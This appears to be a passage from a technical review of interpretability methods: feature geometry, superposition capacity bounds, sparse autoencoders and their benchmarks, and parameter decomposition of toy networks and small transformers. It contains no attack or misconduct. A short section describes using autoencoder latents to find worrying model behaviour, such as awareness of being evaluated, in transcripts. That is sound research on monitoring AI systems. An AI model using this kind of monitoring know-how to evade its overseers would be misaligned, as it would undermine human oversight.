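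Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked for groups that met an approximate version of this definition. In GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 correctly despite having the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and on a similar task with months they answered 125 and 143 of 144. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then changed the position on the circle from one day or month to another and replaced the rest of the day or month token's activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the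 answer almost as much as substituting the complete activation for the other day or month.

The interventions are better evidence than the circles, because the statistics of text can produce a circle whether or not a model uses it, as with the peaks in number representations. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months by applying principal component analysis to their word data, without training a network.

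A method that looks for single directions can miss a feature that spans more than one dimension, or find only part of it. If Monday sits at the top of a circle of days, removing the horizontal direction makes Tuesday and Sunday indistinguishable but leaves Monday with a position of its own, so an ablation tested only on Monday would seem to have done little. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their search missed them. The circles lie in a plane within the activations, so they are evidence against one direction per feature, but not against linear representation in the broader sense.

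### How many features a layer can hold

If the hypothesis is right, one can ask how many features fit into a layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two requirements that researchers often treat as one. The activations must be a sum of feature directions, and a linear probe must be able to read each feature back. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows at most like

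k log(m/k)

With linear probes, it grows at most like

k² log m

and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that one cannot do much better. Both formulas leave out constant factors. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the requirement for the best decoder and quadruples it for linear probes. Giving the probe a bias and an activation function does not help much.

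A layer could therefore hold features that no linear probe can read accurately, and a failed probe would not prove that a feature is absent. But the bound applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible combination of active features. For 34 active features out of 16,384 and a maximum error of 0.5, the construction in the proof uses about 180,000 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes did well with 768 dimensions because interference from many features usually cancels in part, while the proof has to cover cases in which it all adds up.

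These results are theorems about an assumed form of representation, not measurements of a language model. Applying them to a real layer would require the number of features active at once, which nobody knows.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlap in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and these vectors have to overlap because there are many more tokens than dimensions. The vectors' mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the width of the model. In the paper's version of the toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall in the same proportion. After subtracting a part of the loss that does not depend on size, Liu and colleagues found that the language models' loss fell as d to the power −0.91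 ± 0.04.

The overlaps and losses are measurements, but linking them to superposition relies on treating each token as a feature. A language model presumably also represents features such as sentiment or the topic of a paragraph, which have no output vector of their own. Random vectors would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the overlap result does not show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. The loss result could also reflect depth, because the wider models were usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and that they could not separate its effect from that of width.

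If feature directions inside a model behave like these output vectors, greater width alone should make features easier to read. With 34 active features, the typical error would fall from 0.21 at 768 dimensions to 0.06 at 8,192. But a wider model may also have more features active at once, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### The same network with less data

Elhage and colleagues generated new inputs throughout training, so their networks had no fixed set of examples to memorise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of different sizes. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, each active with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the bottleneck had two dimensions.

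With large datasets, the network again stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With small datasets, it stored data points instead of features. The feature directions looked disordered, but the compressed training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Between these extremes, neither arrangement was clear, and the error on new inputs temporarily rose as the dataset grew, a pattern known as *double descent*.

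Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment in a comment published with the paper. His networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and nobody identified the reason for the difference. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, although this rule was less exact for wider bottlenecks. One network can also store both features and individual examples. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, repeating a single example five times was enough for it to replace one of the five features.

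What an interpretability method should recover therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture. A method that returned the pentagon's five features would be correct for one version of the network and wrong for another with the same number of weights but different training data. Some patterns appear constantly in a language model's training data and some passages only a few times, so the model may store both features and individual examples. If a method finds a direction that responds to a single passage, it may have correctly recovered a memorised example. Henighan and colleagues did not test this in a language model, and they leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to one.

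## Sparse autoencoders: from synthetic features to real activations

When feature directions overlap, a method has to find them together instead of one at a time. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. Eight months after applying it to a one-layer transformer, researchers at Anthropic applied it to a commercial language model. It is still disputed whether the features it finds there are the ones the model uses.

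### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list f of numbers, one for each *latent*. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of a:

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is its direction in activation space. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature of the model, and its value in f gives the strength of that feature on the current input. Training minimises

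‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations, where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero. It includes the length of dᵢ because the network could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the directions. The number of latents active on an input is its *L0*. Newer designs control L0 in other ways. *BatchTopK* keeps only the largest values in each batch of inputs, and *JumpReLU* sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

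This loss doesn't measure whether the latents match the model's true features, and sometimes a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and "dog" is active whenever "golden retriever" is. A correct dictionary needs two latents for a text about golden retrievers, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "golden retriever" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "dog" latent is then inactive on golden retrievers. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the "dog" latent would see dogs and not notice that golden retrievers were missing. In the related problem of *feature splitting*, a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with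 several specific ones, such as one for each breed.

More training data does not necessarily help. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a tenfold increase in data improved the reconstructions, raising a score for how well the language model performs with them from 0.916 to 0.952, but the absorption rate also rose from 16% to 37%. With randomly selected data, the absorption rate rose only from 11% to 14%.

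Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested portions of the dictionary, such as the first 128 latents and the first 512, so the early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. According to *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, this stops specialised latents from taking over the role of general ones.

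### From toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first tested sparse autoencoders on toy data, often with fewer than ten independent features. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used one to extract interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time.

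*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger autoencoders were *dead*, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 12 million in use in the largest.

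Some latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues checked their interpretations by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it. They also changed the values of latents and found that the behaviour of the model being studied changed in ways that fit their interpretations.

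These checks are good evidence that the latents are related to the concepts in their descriptions, and the interventions show that the directions affect the model. Neither shows that the dictionary lists the features Claude 3 Sonnet uses. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no gold standard for dictionary quality and used the training loss as a proxy. The training procedure had transferred to a large model, but the evidence that it recovers the true features still came from toy data with a handful of features.

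### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test autoencoders on a larger and more realistic problem, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent can't be active together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features that are not in the same tree are also correlated.

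The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of autoencoders trained on language models. Training one on the synthetic data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs at several levels of sparsity, with five training runs for each. The table gives their scores with an average of 25 active latents, which is roughly how many of the 4,096 most common features are active at once.

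| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| Standard, with the sparsity penalty above | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

F1 measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features after they are paired one to one. Uniqueness is the number of different features matched, divided by the number of latents. The last column measures only reconstruction.

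Matryoshka autoencoders are clearly ahead in this table, but their lead depends on sparsity. With 20 active latents, their F1 is 0.860, compared with 0.824 for JumpReLU, but BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka autoencoders' weaker results at low L0 to dead latents.

None of the designs comes close to a perfect MCC, partly because the dictionary is too small. Suppose it has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, which is present in 30% of the cases where A is. Squared error is lowest when the latent points towards the average of what it has to reconstruct, A + 0.3B, which lowers its cosine similarity with A from 1 to 0.96. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an online post about the benchmark, gave a decoder of this width the correct feature values and trained only its directions, but the MCC was still only about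 0.87.

### Why the best reconstruction has the worst F1

Matching Pursuit autoencoders explain the most variance but are the worst detectors. They have no separate encoder. They select the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder a fixed number of times.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how this can go wrong. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their sum points along feature 2 and has length 0.618. Matching Pursuit therefore selects feature 2 with a value of 0.618. The reconstruction is perfect after one step, but feature 2 was not active, and the method has missed both features that were.

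Such exact coincidences are unlikely in 768 dimensions, but a method that repeatedly searches thousands of latents for the best fit to the remaining error can often find one that overlaps with it by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and the other designs then explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its F1 and MCC fell. An ordinary encoder calculates each latent from one fixed weighted sum, so it is less able to fit the error through chance overlaps. This may be why more elaborate encoders have rarely beaten it.

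Without ground truth, someone who picked the autoencoder with the best reconstruction would have chosen the one with the lowest F1 in the table.

### From known patterns to new predictions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen in those models. Matryoshka autoencoders learn good latents but reconstruct activations poorly, and the reverse is true of Matching Pursuit autoencoders. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. Allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples detect features better than any autoencoder.

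This is encouraging, but the researchers knew all five patterns before they built the benchmark, and they included hierarchy and correlation because these were known to cause problems for autoencoders. The patterns are also coarse, so quite different synthetic datasets might reproduce them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so they could not set these properties to realistic values. The choice of settings can affect which design does best. The ranking held in most of their variations, but when the strength of active features varied widely, the standard design had the best MCC.

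A harder test is whether an improvement found on the benchmark also works on a language model. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes one attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a loop, proposing changes to the autoencoder, testing them on SynthSAEBench and writing reports. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, added a step that corrects the encoder's first estimate.

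On language models, the correction step seemed to fail at the strength that had worked best on synthetic data. At lower strengths, any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. The post suggests that Claude may have tuned the design too closely to one synthetic dataset. It also attributes the results partly to the measures available for language models, since testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computation. So far, the benchmark has reproduced known results, but no new prediction from it has been confirmed.

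The synthetic test is presented only as a lower bound, because a design that fails when features really are linear directions has little hope of working on a language model. This is a reasonable way to reject bad designs, but the standard design's success in one variation suggests repeating the test with several synthetic datasets before rejecting a design.

### Auditing the benchmark for language models

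Without known features, researchers compare autoencoders for language models using indirect measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight of them in what became the standard benchmark. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the benchmark's measures, including one added after its release:

- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on the k most informative latents to recognise attributes such as the language of a text. It uses five datasets.
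- *Sae-probes* is a newer version with 113 datasets.
- *Autointerp* has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description where it will be active.
- *RAVEL* tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of, say, a city ("cause") while leaving its other attributes alone ("disentangle").
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors. It removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
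- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same Gemma-2-2b autoencoder, which had about 65,000 latents, so any variation in the scores had to come from the measure itself. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s was estimated from only five runs, a difference has to exceed 2.78 times s√2, or about 3.9s, to be significant at the 95% level.

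| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
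| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

For example, two autoencoders that score 0.35 and 0.42 on SCR with N = 500 may be equally good. For TPP with N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Averaging three runs per autoencoder lowers the threshold to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula, although the paper gives 1.6s.

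These thresholds cover only noise in the measures. Training adds more noise, because autoencoders with the same design turn out differently when they start from different random weights. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each and could confidently tell the versions apart on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On some of the other scores, including sparse probing with k = 1, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

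A second test followed four autoencoders through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. With the usual N = 10, SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK autoencoders, while TPP rose for all four. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* contains a similar case, in which SCR dropped from 0.229 to −0.084 with ten times as much data. But longer training may really make an autoencoder worse in some respects, as the absorption figures suggest.

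That objection does not apply to the third test, which compared the measures with ground truth. Chanin scored 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench with synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, then correlated these scores with MCC. For SCR, the rank correlation was +0.65 with N = 10 but −0.64 with N = 500, meaning that autoencoders with higher MCC tended to score lower. For TPP, it was −0.03 with N = 10. Sparse probing did best, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features in the dictionary. But at k = 16, nearly all the autoencoders scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all.

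The audit's use of SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular, because SynthSAEBench gets part of its credibility from agreeing with SAEBench about Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. The first two tests avoid this problem because they use only a language model, and SCR and TPP also do poorly on them.

The audit also found that some measures test an autoencoder's encoder but not its decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that every latent had the wrong one, scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp hardly changed, but RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A high autointerp score is therefore no evidence that changing a latent will have the effect its description suggests.

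### Simple classifiers against autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their latents should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. One set of classifiers received the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and another received only the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes.

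To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If autoencoder classifiers add something useful, including them alongside five standard methods should improve the practitioner's results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance also did not improve with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When they corrupted up to half of the training labels, the autoencoder classifier did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

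Autoencoder classifiers also performed worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. A description of the latent based on English examples would not have revealed this problem. Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages.

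An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline may explain this advantage. Their autoencoder classifier beat the baselines on 19.6% of the datasets when it used latents from every token and the baselines used only the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, that figure fell to 8.7%.

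They also noted that even a model's true features might improve classification only a little, so an autoencoder could find them and still lose to a baseline. SynthSAEBench helps here because its true features are known, and a perfect autoencoder would detect them without error. All the original designs did worse than supervised classifiers, so the shortfall on synthetic data comes from the autoencoders and not from the absence of linear features. Chanin cites similar disappointments elsewhere, including a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

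### Interpretable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. These models should contain no learned concepts, yet in many settings their autoencoders had autointerp and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models.

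A likely explanation is that even a network with random weights carries information about its input. A latent that responds to the word "bridge" is easy to describe even if the network computes nothing about bridges. The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on each individual latent. A latent that responds to both pictures and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge is harder to explain this way, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract latents are and routinely using random networks as a control.

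*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment by keeping the language model trained and fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. In sparse probing with five latents, these partly random autoencoders scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. Chanin's stricter control used random weights throughout, with a threshold set to match the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.744 in sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained autoencoder, so training helps, but an autoencoder can get much of that score without it.

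Two autoencoders trained on the same activations also tend to find different latents. Chanin cites a study in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers repeated the training from a different random start. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computation, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between two runs' directions is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. It is hard to argue that a latent is a basic unit of the language model if it appears in one run and not in the next.

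### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may draw attention to something nobody was looking for, which a classifier trained on labeled examples cannot do. For this purpose, it does not matter much if a latent misses half the cases, because researchers can train a better detector once they know what to detect.

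Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders to characterise safety-relevant behaviour, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as valuable for this. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which latents were active. These latents may point to a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated, which researchers can then look for in other transcripts.

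The update also acknowledges that even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of which concern grammar or particular words. One proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder's most active latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the top latent of the one trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

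Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well the two kinds of latents described conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. It preferred the averaged latents 77% of the time, but they were less specific. Using them, it picked the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% using ordinary latents. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they compare only two kinds of autoencoder, not simpler ways of investigating a transcript.

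Kantamneni and colleagues offer some independent support for the defence. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. This single latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression. Another latent led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems, and they count this against autoencoders. But by then they already knew what to look for because of the autoencoder latents.

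Discovery still depends on the descriptions being at least roughly right. One latent in the same study identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone browsing the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Latents from random networks can also have convincing descriptions, so a description is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new text and by intervention.

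Discovering a feature also requires a dictionary that contains it. On SynthSAEBench, nearly every Matryoshka latent matches a different true feature, but 4,096 latents can cover at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. Chanin assumes that the covered features are mainly the common ones. Templeton and colleagues likewise described their set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet as incomplete. The feature for a dangerous behaviour that rarely appears in the training text could easily be missing.

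## Parameter decomposition: from regression networks to a small language model

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations but doesn't show which weights produced them. *Parameter decomposition* writes the weights themselves as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few parts on any one input. Researchers developed the method on bottleneck and regression networks, and in 2026 they applied it to a complete but small language model. A version that had passed its tests on small networks had problems on language models. Researchers also found that one of the test networks did not work as many had assumed.

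### Four requirements

In the bottleneck network with five inputs and two dimensions, for example, we can split the weight matrix W into five parts, each a matrix that keeps the column for one input and has zeros elsewhere. The five parts add up to W, and if only input 3 is active, the network gives almost the same output with part 3 alone. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that standard matrix decompositions, such as singular value decomposition, could find at most two parts here, because the bottleneck has only two dimensions.

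Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the parts of a network:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the parts it does not need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network would count as one big part. Testing every combination helps catch invented parts. Suppose a model has a single weight and computes y = 2x. Someone could write 2 as 2 + 2 − 2 and call the terms a "dog" part, a "cat" part and a spare part. They could then claim that the model uses the dog part on texts about dogs, uses the cat part on texts about cats and never uses the spare part. The terms add up to 2 and each text needs only one of them, but the model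 doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. Switching on the cat part too during a text about dogs reveals the problem, because the output becomes 4x instead of 2x.

A more elaborate version of this trick would give each training example its own part and add a leftover part so that all the parts sum to the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every output without explaining any of them. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a milder form of the same problem.

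These requirements are useful for method transfer because researchers can check them on a language model without knowing its true parts. They can add up the parts, count how many are in use and try removing the rest. These tests can reveal a problem with the decomposition but can't prove that its parts are the right ones.

### From attribution to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the earliest version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the k parts that have the highest estimates, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Other terms in the loss keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights and penalise parts of high *rank*. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction in its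 input and writes to a single direction in its output.

APD had three practical problems. First, each part was as large as the whole network, so decomposing the 100-function regression network, which had 100,000 trained weights, into 130 parts required storing 13 million numbers. Second, the researcher had to choose k in advance, and APD found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Third, APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part, and these linear estimates can be far off.

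*Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced later in 2025, addressed all three. It splits each weight matrix into parts of rank one. For a 50 by 1,000 matrix, each part takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. In place of k and the gradients, SPD trains small networks to predict the *causal importance* g of each part on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). During training, it multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so an essential part stays fully on while a removable one can be anywhere from off to fully on. The output must still match the original model's, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero, so only parts whose removal would change the output should keep a high g.

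The bottleneck networks show the improvement. In the table, direction is the average cosine similarity between each true part and its closest match, and length is the size of that match relative to the true part. Both should be 1.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

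SPD also worked on a variation where APD failed. Bushnaq and colleagues added a matrix that passed the bottleneck's two numbers on unchanged. SPD correctly found five parts for the inputs and two for the extra matrix, although it could have used 20 for each.

### What the regression network computes

The 100-function network was meant to be a harder test. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each. It stores each input along a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its 50 neurons read from and write to that space. The inputs pass through to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU terms.

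The trained network spread each function over several neurons. Its average loss was lower than that of the obvious solution, which uses the 50 neurons to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored function adds no loss when its input is negative and x² when it is positive, which averages 1/6 over active inputs. Ignoring half of the functions therefore gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

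This looked like computation in superposition, in which functions that are rarely needed together share neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* used a separate term, *compressed computation*, because its authors suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an accident of the design. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output picks up a little of every other active input. The neurons have to correct for this leakage as well as compute the ReLU terms, which makes their real target

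ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of the corrections. Bhagat and colleagues showed that one can drop the 1,000-dimensional space, train a plain network with 50 neurons on this target and get the same results.

They could then vary M. With M set to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. When M was a random table, the loss fell as its entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. To test whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to 0.083.

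The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M was most positive, plausibly because mixing makes some directions matter more than others, so 50 neurons can do well by covering the most important ones. A solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone also beat 0.083 for some sizes of M, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

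Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss instead. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half of the functions and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. Mean squared error favours ignoring half of the functions (0.50 against 0.64), whereas the mean fourth power of the error, which L⁴ loss uses, favours sharing the network among all of them (0.41 against 0.50).

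Accordingly, the network trained on squared error learned only half of the functions, while the one trained on the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. Under the fourth power, learning only half would have given a loss about 28 times higher. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output weights identify the input from the set that is on. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on every pair of inputs with sets of equal size. When they moved the activity caused by one input onto the other input's neurons, the largest output always belonged to the other input. Given the list of sets, three numbers are enough to describe a network whose loss is only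 1.13 times that of the trained one.

### What the dispute means for the methods

The dispute takes away the evidence that APD and SPD can separate computations in superposition, but it does not make their decompositions of the original network wrong. SPD's parts closely matched the trained weights in how much each neuron contributed to each function, and that comparison holds however the network achieves its low loss.

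The test may also have been easier than it looked. As in the bottleneck, the weights that read an inactive input multiply a value near zero, so the input matrix splits into one part per input. A method would probably find about 100 parts whether the neurons were computing 100 functions or largely correcting for the leakage, so it could pass without separating any shared computation.

The network trained on the fourth power would be a better test, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run APD and SPD on it. The results would still not settle whether language models compute in superposition, because developers don't train them with either of these losses.

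### First attempts on transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original version estimated a part's importance from one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it might treat both uses of "bank" alike, although the second matters more for understanding "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention step so that importance could depend on the other tokens.

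The first test used a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token after it, which is the task of an induction head. SPD found a single part in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices, and 11 parts in the last, which carries the identity of the token to copy. This is the expected circuit, in which the first layer gives each position information about the token before it and the second layer uses that information to find the token to copy.

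Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active parts. Removing one or two directions from the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

These effects are real and occur in a language model, but two sentences constrain the decomposition only weakly. Most of the parts aren't needed for them, so training can turn the unused parts into a new shortcut that gives the right answers without reflecting how GPT-2 computes them. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

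### Why random removal was not enough

When Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to language models, they found several problems that the toy networks had not revealed. The main one was that removing parts at random tests typical combinations, while the requirement covers all combinations.

A simple calculation shows why this could go unnoticed in small networks. Take n supposedly removable parts, half of which raise the output by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. With all of them on, these effects cancel. If SPD multiplies each part by a random number between 0 and 1, the output typically changes by 0.01 × √(n/12). Removing only the parts that lower the output changes it by 0.01 × n/2. The worst case is therefore √(3n) times the typical one, which is about 8 times for the 20 parts used in the smallest bottleneck test and about 170 times for 10,000 parts.

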